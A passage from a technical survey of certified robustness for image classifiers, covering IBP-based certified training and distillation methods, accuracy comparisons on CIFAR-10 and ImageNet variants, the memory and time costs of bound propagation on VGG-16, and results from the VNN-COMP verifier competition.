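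$$L_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\ell\bigl(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\bigr) + \alpha\,\ell\bigl(\hat z_K(\epsilon), y\bigr).$$

Another version, CC-IBP, averages the margins at the attacked image with the worst-case margins from IBP, then computes the cross-entropy. Because cross-entropy is convex, the CC-IBP loss is never larger than the MTL-IBP loss for the same $\alpha$.

The best values of $\alpha$, the weight on the IBP loss, are often tiny. De Palma used 0.004 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.002 on Tiny ImageNet, but 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which weights the adversarial and IBP losses equally. The best recipe at small radii is therefore adversarial training with a small IBP term. A small weight can still have a large effect, since cross-entropy grows almost linearly when a margin is very negative. If IBP's worst margin is $-250$, the worst-case loss is about 250, and a weight of 0.004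 adds 1 to the total.

### Learning from networks that cannot be certified

Two methods from 2026 use knowledge distillation to take advantage of the higher accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Each trains such a network as a teacher, then trains a student network to imitate the teacher while keeping the student's own IBP bounds tight.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds to the CC-IBP loss the squared distance between the teacher's and the student's activations just before the last layer. The teacher's activations are computed on the original image. The student's are a blend of its activations under attack and its IBP bounds, using the same $\alpha$ as the rest of the loss. Averaged over six runs at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 79.83% for CC-IBP to 81.59%, and verified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point, but the change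 in verified accuracy was within the variation between runs.

AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, compares class probabilities instead:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr) + \alpha\,\ell\bigl(\hat z_K(\epsilon), y\bigr).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The student receives the attacked image but is trained to match the teacher's output on the clean one. If the teacher gives the correct class 60% and a rival 30%, the first term is smallest when the student's margin between them is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Training on the label alone has no such stopping point, because a larger margin always lowers the cross-entropy. Melis and colleagues suggest that matching the teacher makes the objective smoother.

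The student must match its teacher on attacked images to inherit the teacher's robustness. In a CIFAR-10 experiment without an IBP term, a student that matched its teacher only on clean images had higher standard accuracy than the teacher, but its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 0.52%, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. A student that matched the teacher on attacked images reached 41.64% under the same attack.

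### The accuracy reached so far

Each cell in the next table gives standard accuracy followed by verified accuracy, in percent. The networks in every row except the first come from comparisons centred on CNN-7.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 | 70.16 / 50.02 | 49.49 / 32.04 | not tested | exact solver |
| IBP, CTBench | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 | branch and bound |
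| CROWN-IBP, CTBench | 67.60 / 53.97 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 | branch and bound |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 | branch and bound |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 | branch and bound |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 | OVAL, up to 600 s per image |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 | α,β-CROWN |

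Progress on CIFAR-10 has depended heavily on the perturbation size. At 2/255, verified accuracy has risen by 15 points since 2018 and standard accuracy by 9 to 11 points. At 8/255, well-tuned IBP is within 0.6 points of the best verified accuracy in the table, so later methods have mainly improved standard accuracy.

AD-CERT has the highest verified accuracy in all three settings and CC-Dist the highest standard accuracy, but some of the differences are too small to rank the methods reliably. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 0.32 points in verified accuracy. The CC-Dist figure comes from the first of De Palma's six runs, which averaged 35.05% with a 95% confidence interval of half a point either way.

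ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels is the hardest of these benchmarks because it has 1,000 classes. All the results below are for a radius of 1/255.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2018 | 51.16% | no useful bound | none succeeded |
| Adversarial, 2018 | 48.48% | no useful bound | none succeeded |
| IBP, 2018 | 15.96% | 6.13% | IBP |
| CROWN-IBP, 2020 | 16.23% | 8.73% | bounds without branching |
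| SABR, tested in 2024 | 20.33% | 12.39% | OVAL, up to 1,800 s per image |
| Exp-IBP (an expressive loss), 2024 | 22.73% | 13.30% | OVAL, up to 1,800 s per image |
| CC-IBP, retuned in 2026 | 26.41% | 13.56% | OVAL, up to 600 s per image |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 28.62% | 14.12% | OVAL, up to 600 s per image |

The first certified result, by Gowal and colleagues, had a verified error of 93.87%. Xu and colleagues lowered it to 91.27% in 2020 using loss fusion, which makes CROWN-IBP training practical for so many classes. CC-Dist lowers it to 85.88%, averaged over six runs. Verified accuracy has therefore more than doubled since 2018, but six out of seven images still have no certificate, and standard accuracy is far below the 51.16% that ordinary training reaches.

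These rows differ in more than the training method. Gowal and colleagues used a wide residual network and tested it on 10,000 images cropped to 56 by 56 pixels, while De Palma used CNN-7 and all 50,000 validation images. Some of the improvement comes from the verifier, since branch and bound can certify images that IBP alone would leave undecided.

### Is the method, the tuning or the task to blame?

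De Palma's comparison of teachers and students separates the accuracy lost by making a network robust from the accuracy lost by making it provably robust. Each teacher and its student have the same architecture. "Under attack" refers to AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Dataset and radius | Teacher, standard | Teacher, under attack | Student, standard | Student, under attack | Student, verified |
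|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 43.78% | 32.30% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 28.17% | 17.87% | 13.96% |

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, making the network certifiable lowers its standard accuracy by 23 points. The student's provable accuracy is 35.52%, and the teacher's worst-case accuracy is at most 41.62%, only about six points higher. Most of the student's shortfall from 100% therefore comes from the difficulty of training any robust classifier of this kind at that radius. The loss of standard accuracy comes mainly from requiring a proof.

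Judging by the students' accuracy under attack, perfect verification could raise their verified accuracy by at most 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 3.9 points on the small ImageNet images, so any larger gain would require a different network.

The task does not seem to require so large a loss of accuracy. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy on the small ImageNet images by less than three points, though this is not conclusive because nobody knows how robust the resulting network is. SortNet provides direct evidence against a fixed limit for the task. Its architecture guarantees that its outputs never change by more than its inputs do, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it reaches 40.39% verified and 54.84% standard accuracy. Its verified accuracy is about five points higher than that of the best ReLU networks, at nearly the same standard accuracy.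 On Tiny ImageNet, however, it reaches only 18.18% verified and 25.69% standard accuracy, so its design is not a general solution.

Tuning explains many of the differences between certified training methods. On Tiny ImageNet, CTBench reports 30.58% standard and 20.96% verified accuracy for SABR, but an earlier evaluation by De Palma and colleagues obtained 38.68% and 25.85% with the same method. On the small ImageNet images, De Palma reduced the IBP weight of CC-IBP from 0.05 to 0.005. The retuned method's standard accuracy was 3.7 points higher than the best earlier result, while distillation then added only 2.2 points.

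A method's published result can be hard to reproduce in another setup. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their library with their own teacher, its verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 59.80%, almost five points below the 64.60% that De Palma reports. AD-CERT reached 65.20% in the same setup, 5.4 points above CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow this gap, and the much smaller difference between the two methods' best published results suggests that it would.

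Kaulen and colleagues argue that methods should be compared by their Pareto fronts rather than by single configurations, because every method can trade standard accuracy for verified accuracy. A method's Pareto front consists of the settings for which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They find it with an automated search that adjusts all the important settings together, including the learning rate, schedule lengths, training radius and IBP loss weight. A quick incomplete verifier guides the search, and a complete one checks the final networks.

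The search often found settings that improved on published results in both respects, which suggests that many earlier comparisons used poorly tuned methods. Once all methods were tuned this way, recent progress was smaller than the original papers had claimed, especially at larger radii. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP did better where stronger guarantees mattered more.

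Better tuning can explain differences of several points, but no published setting comes close to closing the 23-point gap in standard accuracy at 8/255. IBP's restrictions on the weights are a more convincing explanation, because they grow with the radius, as the gap on CIFAR-10 does.

The absolute figures may also be slightly too high, because De Palma tuned on the same images used for evaluation, a practice he notes is common in the field. Each certificate still holds for its own image, but the same network may certify a somewhat smaller share of new images.

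## How much time and memory do the bounds take on an ImageNet-sized model?

The certified ImageNet results described so far come from images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Standard ImageNet classifiers take 224-by-224 images, which have about 12 times as many pixels. Interval bound propagation (IBP) can process a network of that size in milliseconds, but its bounds prove little unless the network was trained for them. Linear bounds are tighter, but a direct implementation of the more precise modes would need terabytes of memory.

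### How many passes each mode needs

Xu and colleagues compare the modes' running times with $r$, the time of one ordinary pass through the network. IBP computes two numbers per neuron instead of one, so it takes $O(r)$ time, a constant multiple of an ordinary pass. Backward mode carries one coefficient per neuron for each of the $D_y$ outputs, so it takes $O(D_y r)$ time if the intermediate bounds come from a method as fast as IBP. Forward mode carries one coefficient per neuron for each of the $D_x$ perturbed input values, so it takes $O(D_x r)$ time. Adding a backward pass at the end does not change that order if $D_x$ is much larger than $D_y$.

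Pure backward mode, the original CROWN, runs a backward pass for every neuron that needs intermediate bounds. This takes $O(Nr)$ time, where $N$ counts these neurons and the outputs, and $r$ is the time of an ordinary pass through the network. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) gives $O(n^2m^3)$ for DeepPoly, which works the same way, on a network with $n$ layers of $m$ neurons. This matches $O(Nr)$, because such a network has $nm$ neurons to bound and an ordinary pass takes about $nm^2$ multiplications.

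The estimates below apply these formulas to VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. The network has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ inputs, 13,555,712 ReLUs and 1,000 outputs. One ordinary pass takes about 15.5 billion multiplications. The time estimates assume ten trillion multiplications per second, a round figure for a modern GPU. For the linear modes, they cover either the lower or the upper bounds, not both.

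| Mode | Order of time | Passes for VGG-16 | Estimated time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | $O(r)$ | about 2 | 3 milliseconds |
| IBP+Backward | $O(D_y r)$ | 1,000 | 1.5 seconds |
| Forward, Forward+Backward | $O(D_x r)$ | 150,528 | 4 minutes |
| Pure backward | $O(Nr)$ | 13.6 million | 5.8 hours |

The estimate for pure backward mode is nearly four times too high because most of VGG-16's ReLUs are in the early layers, and backward passes that start there are short. Adding up the actual lengths of the passes gives about 1.6 hours. The 3.2 million ReLUs after the first convolution need no backward pass, since IBP is exact for a single affine layer.

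The methods differ less on small networks. Lyu and colleagues timed them on an MNIST classifier with one GPU. IBP took 0.006 seconds per image, CROWN-IBP 0.011, their forward-style linear bound propagation (LBP) 0.027, and CROWN 0.25. CROWN was only about 40 times slower than IBP because a GPU can run many backward passes at once as long as their coefficients fit in its memory.

### What the coefficients take up

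VGG-16's widest layers are its first two convolutions, each with $224 \times 224 \times 64 = 3{,}211{,}264$ neurons. Each value takes four bytes in float32, the usual number format.

| What the method stores at this width | Number of values | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, both limits | $2 \times 3{,}211{,}264$ | 26 MB |
| Backward mode for 1,000 outputs, one side | $1{,}000 \times 3{,}211{,}264$ | 12.8 GB |
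| Forward mode, one side | $3{,}211{,}264 \times 150{,}528$ | 1.9 TB |
| Pure backward mode between the first two layers, one side | $3{,}211{,}264^2$ | 41 TB |

These products match the general formulas that Lyu and colleagues derive. CROWN's memory grows with the largest product of two layer sizes, and LBP's grows with the number of inputs times the size of the largest layer.

A program can compute a backward matrix in batches of rows, because each row belongs to one output and does not depend on the others. Handling 100 classes at a time takes 1.3 GB per side. In pure backward mode, the program can also bound a layer's neurons in batches. This saves memory but doesn't change the number of passes. Forward mode is harder to divide, because each ReLU's limits depend on all the columns in its row and the next layer may need any of the rows.

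Forward mode becomes practical when few inputs vary, because it needs columns only for the perturbed values. If an attacker can change only a 10 by 10 square of the image, it needs 300 columns, and memory falls from 1.9 TB to 3.9 GB. Xu and colleagues suggest forward mode for generative models, which can have few inputs and many outputs.

Dense matrices can exceed GPU memory well below ImageNet's size. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, CROWN needed more than 12 GB to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. A larger CIFAR-10 network did not fit on their GPU either, and on a CPU each image took about half an hour.

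### Most of the coefficients are zero

A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small window of the layer before it. VGG-16's filters are 3 by 3, so a neuron in the second layer depends on $3 \times 3 \times 64 = 576$ of the 3.2 million neurons in the first. More than 99.9% of its row in the dense matrix is therefore zero. Storing only the entries inside each window takes 7.4 GB instead of the 41 TB in the table.

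Müller and colleagues build their verifier, GPUPoly, on this observation. For each neuron, they find the earlier neurons that its bound can refer to, which they call its dependence set. GPUPoly packs the coefficients for this set into a small dense matrix, so it can still use fast GPU matrix multiplication. The auto_LiRPA library stores similar windows, called patches.

The coefficients start out even more compact than this. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so 36,864 weights describe the whole second layer of VGG-16. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, use a small one-dimensional network to show how the backward pass loses this repetition. The network has two convolutions, with filters $v$ and $w$ of width three, and a ReLU between them. If $w$ has no negative weights, a lower bound on output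 $k$ is

$$y_k \ge \sum_{i=0}^{2} w_i\, \alpha_{k+i}\,\bigl(v_0 x_{k+i} + v_1 x_{k+i+1} + v_2 x_{k+i+2}\bigr),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the lower slope of ReLU $j$. At first every output has the same three coefficients, $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The slopes differ from one position to the next, so after the ReLU each output needs three coefficients of its own. After the first convolution it needs five, because the windows overlap and widen.

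In VGG-16, the windows widen until they are nearly as wide as the image. The following table gives the memory needed for the matrix that expresses each layer's lower or upper linear bounds in terms of the input. Forward mode stores this matrix, and a backward pass from the same layer ends with a matrix of the same shape. The last column counts only the part of each window inside the image, because many windows in the deeper layers extend past its edge.

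| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Window on the image, in pixels | All coefficients | Windows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3,211,264 | 3 × 3 | 1,934 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 4th | 1,605,632 | 14 × 14 | 967 GB | 3.7 GB |
| 7th | 802,816 | 40 × 40 | 483 GB | 14 GB |
| 10th | 401,408 | 92 × 92 | 242 GB | 33 GB |
| 13th | 100,352 | 196 × 196 | 60 GB | 28 GB |

Windows save nearly all the memory in the first layer but only about half in the last. They don't shrink the 12.8 GB matrix that links the 1,000 outputs to the first layer, because the fully connected layers make every output depend on the whole image. They help most in computing the intermediate bounds, where they reduce the largest forward matrix from 1.9 TB to 33 GB.

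Müller and colleagues put the limit for dense GPU implementations at about 170,000 neurons, but GPUPoly could prove robustness for a 34-layer residual network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds. A 34-layer ResNet is that small only on images of about CIFAR-10's size; at 224 by 224 pixels it would have about 3.6 million neurons. GPUPoly also guarantees that rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof. This requires it to carry out every operation on intervals, so it cannot use standard matrix libraries.

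Singh and colleagues' tool, Scepter, ran DeepPoly on all 13.6 million neurons of VGG-16. The other DeepPoly tools in their comparison, including auto_LiRPA and GPUPoly, could not finish analyzing this network. The largest network any of them finished was a ResNet34 with about 968,000 neurons. Scepter also finished a ResNet50 with 2.94 million neurons, but that is its size for 32 by 32 images. At full size it has about 9.6 million, so VGG-16 is the better test of ImageNet scale. Finishing an analysis means only that the tool returned bounds, which may be too loose to prove anything.

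Scepter saves time by determining once, from the network's architecture, which coefficients can be nonzero. It then generates a program that can be reused for other weights and images. General tools repeat this step in every analysis, often leaving the GPU idle in the meantime. Knowing the pattern of nonzero coefficients in advance also lets Scepter process independent groups of neurons separately and free large matrices sooner. For DeepPoly, Scepter was on average 5.69 times faster than auto_LiRPA and 6.57 times faster than GPUPoly on networks that both tools completed. Across all the analyses tested, Neuton, the system Scepter builds on, used 2.6 times as much peak GPU memory as Scepter. Scepter's bounds are the same as those of the general method, apart from rounding.

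### Bounding fewer neurons and fewer classes

Pure backward mode can also skip the backward passes for neurons whose ReLUs are stable, meaning that the ReLU's input cannot change sign. The tool in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) first runs IBP through the whole network. It keeps the IBP limits for neurons that IBP shows to be stable and runs backward passes only for the rest. The looser limits add no error at a stable ReLU because its output is an exact linear function of its input.

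How much this saves depends on training. If 95% of the neurons are unstable, as in the normally trained network of Lyu and colleagues, VGG-16 still needs nearly ten million backward passes for the layers after its first. After IBP training, most neurons are dead, so few need a pass. Smaller perturbations also leave more neurons stable, but in a deep network IBP's intervals may be too wide to prove that they are.

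GPUPoly can stop a backward pass before it reaches the input. At each layer, it substitutes the bounds already known for that layer's neurons, which gives a valid but looser bound on the neuron it started from. It skips the remaining steps when they would not improve the result. For example, once a bound shows that a ReLU is stable, a tighter bound cannot improve the linear limits on the ReLU's output.

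The final pass is smaller when a simpler method has already proved some of an ImageNet image's 999 margins positive, because the verifier then needs linear bounds only for the rest. If only one rival class remains, the verifier needs one row of coefficients, which takes about 13 MB at VGG-16's widest layer.

### Loss fusion

Certified training requires bounds for every image in every pass through the data, so even one backward row per class is too much with 200 or 1,000 classes. However, training requires only an upper bound on the loss, which is a single number, rather than the individual margins.

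Let $v_i = z_i - z_y$ be the lead of rival $i$ over the correct class $y$. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log S$, with

$$S(x) = 1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,v_i(x)}.$$

CROWN-IBP finds a separate upper limit for each lead, with one backward row per class, and inserts these limits into the formula. Xu and colleagues instead treat $S$ as the network's only output, a technique they call loss fusion. The exponential function is convex, so if IBP has shown that $v_i$ lies in $[l_i, u_i]$, the chord is an upper bound:

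$$e^{\,v_i} \le e^{\,l_i} + \frac{e^{\,u_i} - e^{\,l_i}}{u_i - l_i}\,(v_i - l_i).$$

The chords sum to one linear function of the leads, which backward mode propagates to the input as a single row. This reduces the time from $O(Kr)$ for $K$ classes to $O(r)$, the same order as IBP.

Combining the classes this early can also tighten the bound. Suppose the leads of two rivals are $v_1 = h$ and $v_2 = -h$, with $h$ in $[-1, 1]$. Each lead can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives $S \le 1 + 2e \approx 6.44$ and a loss of at most 1.86. With loss fusion, the slopes of the two chords cancel, which gives $S \le 1 + e + e^{-1} \approx 4.09$ and a loss of at most 1.41, the true maximum.

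Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser than the CROWN-IBP bound if both methods start from the same limits on the margins. This guarantee does not apply in training, because loss fusion takes these limits from IBP while CROWN-IBP uses linear bounds for them.

### Measured cost on Tiny ImageNet

Xu and colleagues measured training on Tiny ImageNet with four GPUs that had 44 GB of memory in total. Each cell below gives the total memory and the time for one pass through the training data, with batches of 100 images.

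| Network | Ordinary training | IBP | Linear bounds with loss fusion | Linear bounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 4.22 GB, 57 s | 7.12 GB, 112 s | 10.57 GB, 163 s | out of memory |
| ResNeXt | 4.31 GB, 93 s | 7.05 GB, 191 s | 11.66 GB, 338 s | out of memory |
| DenseNet | 8.55 GB, 135 s | 20.55 GB, 319 s | 34.81 GB, 514 s | out of memory |
| WideResNet | 10.91 GB, 133 s | 24.05 GB, 408 s | 39.08 GB, 636 s | out of memory |

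IBP took two to three times as long as ordinary training, as expected for a method that computes two limits per neuron. Linear bounds with loss fusion took three to five times as long and needed 2.5 to 4.1 times the memory.

Some networks could train without loss fusion if the batches were small enough, but DenseNet and WideResNet ran out of memory even with one image per GPU. CNN-7 fit in memory with batches of 12 images, but a pass through the data took 4,344 seconds. With loss fusion, it could use batches of 600 and took 98 seconds, about 44 times faster. ResNeXt was 47 times faster. The library's documentation, auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, gives a similar speedup of about 50 and calls loss fusion essential for training with linear bounds on Tiny ImageNet or downscaled ImageNet.

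Loss fusion saves less on CIFAR-10 because the dataset has only ten classes. It reduced CNN-7's time per pass from 56 to 33 seconds and its memory from 20.52 to 10.34 GB.

These networks took images cropped to 56 by 56 pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 16 times as many pixels, so the 39 GB that held 100 images for WideResNet would hold only about six. Training would be slow and expensive, but GPUs with more memory could do it. Loss fusion has largely removed the number of classes as an obstacle, but training with the bounds still takes a few times as much time and memory as ordinary training.

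### Dividing the work between GPUs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models to the auto_LiRPA library and tested them on two GPUs. The first, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU half of every weight matrix and half of the corresponding coefficients. Their test network had 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, and its weights alone take about 4 GB. Tensor parallelism nearly halved peak memory per GPU, from 26,826 MB to 13,513 MB.

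Dividing layers across GPUs makes the bounds looser in deeper networks. Computing precise intermediate bounds for a ReLU between two divided layers would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step of a backward pass, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin use IBP there instead. This substitution caused the large losses of precision in their deeper MNIST networks, described earlier. For two-layer networks, the bounds matched those from a single GPU almost to the last digit.

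The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage of the weights across GPUs. The GPUs assemble each layer's full weight matrix just before computing that layer and discard it right after. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39% for fully connected networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, but the saving was negligible for layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer.

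The saving is smaller than half because every GPU still holds the backward coefficients in full. Vorobyov and Ilyushin approximate peak memory for $d$ layers of width $h$ on $P$ GPUs by

$$h^2\left(\frac dP + 1 + C\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once. On one GPU it is $(d + C)h^2$. With four layers and $C = 4$, the formula predicts that even an unlimited number of GPUs would save only 37.5%. The savings they measured were larger than the formula predicts for two GPUs, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows why adding GPUs helps less and less.

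Sharding the weights would save little memory on VGG-16, because its 138 million weights take only about 0.55 GB, compared with 12.8 GB for one side of the backward matrix. Dividing the outputs across GPUs would make more sense, since their rows are independent. Four GPUs could each handle 250 classes without exchanging any coefficients during the final pass.

### Memory in branch and bound

Branch and bound works on many cases at once and stores separate ReLU slopes for each, so its memory use grows with the number of cases in a batch. On an MNIST network with about 1.5 MB of weights, Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of 212 MB when α,β-CROWN processed 512 cases per batch and 1,537 MB with 4,096. The slopes took up nearly all of the 1,537 MB. Sharding the weights saved nothing and added about 4 MB of overhead. A CIFAR-100 residual network had about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB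 of slopes.

Storing one slope per ReLU for VGG-16 takes 54 MB per case per margin. A batch of 512 cases would need about 28 GB for a single margin, not counting the gradients needed to tune the slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore see splitting the slopes across GPUs as the next step.

The search also has to store every unresolved case in memory. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on two MNIST models trained at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and tested at 0.15. More memory or other settings might have let it finish. Limiting the running time or the number of cases does not prevent this failure, because memory use also depends on how much data each case needs and how many cases the program processes at once.

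### Which obstacle comes first

IBP needs only about twice as much memory as an ordinary pass, so memory is not an obstacle at any of these sizes. Its problem is loose bounds, and how loose they are depends more on the network's depth (16 layers for VGG-16) and training than on image size.

With linear bounds, the network size at which memory runs out depends on the implementation. Dense versions of pure backward mode run out at sizes between those of small CIFAR-10 networks and about 170,000 neurons. Versions that exploit convolutions had reached a million neurons by 2020, and Scepter has now handled 13.6 million. Below these limits, precision is again the main difficulty, because linear bounds also loosen with depth and branch and bound can tighten them only so far in the time available.

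IBP+Backward fits in GPU memory for ImageNet-sized networks even without these improvements. Both sides of VGG-16's backward matrix take about 26 GB, and each GPU that Vorobyov and Ilyushin used has 48 GB. Smaller GPUs can process the classes in batches. But the method uses IBP's intervals to choose the lines that bound each ReLU. In an ordinarily trained VGG-16, these intervals would be extremely wide in the later layers, so the final linear bounds would probably prove very little. Tighter intermediate bounds require forward mode or pure backward mode, which are limited by memory and time on networks this large.

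## What has been certified on full-size ImageNet classifiers, and by which methods?

Three families of methods have certified classifiers that take full-size ImageNet images, 224 by 224 pixels or more. Bound propagation works on an existing network, but at this size its results cover only a few selected properties. Randomized smoothing and networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant certify large shares of the test images, but they measure perturbations in the $\ell_2$ norm and need a classifier built or run in a special way.

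### VGG-16 in the verification competition

VNN-COMP, the annual verifier competition, tests every tool on the same networks and properties, with the same time limits, on rented machines of equal price. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result.

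One benchmark has 18 properties for VGG-16 on ImageNet images, with a total time limit of six hours, or an average of 20 minutes per property. The smallest properties let a single randomly chosen pixel vary, and the largest let all 150,528 input values vary. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties on a machine with a 24 GB GPU. Vibecheck proved 16, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. ACT, nnenum and NNV also entered but solved none.

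These proofs are unusual at this scale because they apply to the original network. But the benchmark's description gives only the number of pixels that vary, not how much each may change, so the result can't be compared with a standard radius such as 1/255. Eighteen properties of such different sizes also don't provide a verified accuracy.

### Why a few pixels say little about the whole image

The number of varying pixels matters a great deal, as a linear margin shows. If only the input values in a set $S$ may move, each by up to $\delta$, the margin can fall by at most

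$$\delta \sum_{i \in S} |w_i|.$$

Suppose all the weights of a linear classifier have the same size, $|w|$. One pixel has three colour values, and moving all three by 1, the full range from black to white, can lower the margin by $3|w|$. Moving every value in the image by 1/50,176, or about 0.005/255, can lower it by the same amount. A certificate for one pixel at full strength could therefore be no harder to obtain than one for the whole image at a radius 200 times smaller than 1/255. Real networks are not linear and some pixels matter more than others, but the difference in scale is similar.

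Certificates for separate pixels also can't be combined into one for the whole image. Suppose the margin is 1 and each of two pixels can lower it by up to 0.6. If only one changes, the margin stays at or above 0.4, so both single-pixel properties hold, but if both change, it can fall to $-0.2$. Even separate proofs for all 50,176 pixels would not rule out a misclassification when two of them change together.

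Sparse perturbations also take less computation to verify. In VGG-16's first layer, changing a single pixel affects at most nine positions, or 576 of the 3.2 million neurons. The rest stay constant and need no relaxation. The affected region grows with depth, but far fewer ReLUs become unstable than when the whole image varies.

Another benchmark in the same competition shows that the choice of property can matter more than the size of the network. It uses six networks based on CNN-7, all far smaller than VGG-16, trained with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 problems, 2,994 timed out. He then selected 60 problems, including 18 that had timed out and 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN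 solved 38 of the 60 and left the rest undecided.

One of these networks reaches 83.54% standard and 66.04% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, slightly above the best results in the earlier comparison. A wider version reaches 85.37% standard accuracy but only 60.28% verified accuracy, and verification timed out on 14.33% of its test images. Better verification could recover some of the lost verified accuracy.

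### Vision transformers are still small

The competition's vision transformer benchmark uses CIFAR-10, not ImageNet. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to let the patches exchange information. Attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, so a verifier needs linear bounds for products as well as activations. If $x \ge l_x$ and $y \ge l_y$, then $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$, which gives the lower bound

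$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y.$$

Similar inequalities give the upper bounds. The softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, needs a relaxation of its own.

The two networks in the benchmark have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, compared with about 86 million for a standard ImageNet vision transformer. One has two layers and divides the image into four patches; the other has three layers and 16 patches. Both use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. Their accuracies on unperturbed images are 59.78% and 62.21%.

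Each of the 200 properties lets all 3,072 input values change by up to 1/255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds. The benchmark leaves out images that a simple CROWN-like method could certify and images for which PGD, run with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found a counterexample. The tools reported the following numbers of proofs.

| Tool | Properties reported as proved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
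| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's perfect score needs independent confirmation. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample, and this benchmark excludes nearly every image for which a counterexample is easy to find. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. All 200 properties may be true, but the 123 that α,β-CROWN verified are a safer indication of what current methods can prove.

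Larger vision transformers appear in the competition's cGAN benchmark, whose networks have up to 68 million parameters. Each network joins an image generator to a second network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the generated picture. Only five inputs vary (the requested distance and four noise values), so the region to verify has far fewer dimensions than a ball around an image. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 problems.

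### Tighter bounds for $\ell_2$ perturbations

Most bound propagation methods work much better for the $\ell_\infty$ ball than for the $\ell_2$ ball. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to the intervals around each activation function's input in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. Together these intervals form a box, and the smallest box around an $n$-dimensional ball has corners $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The linear bounds on the ReLUs must hold throughout this box, although most of it is unreachable.

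SDP-CROWN, an earlier method by members of the same group, adds an ellipsoid to the box at each layer. Semidefinite programming (SDP) is a kind of optimisation that handles such curved sets well but is usually too slow for large networks. SDP-CROWN stays fast by keeping the ellipsoid's axes parallel to the coordinate axes, but this loses precision when a layer stretches and rotates the set.

Suppose $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$ and a layer computes

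$$y_1 = x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 - 0.1x_2.$$

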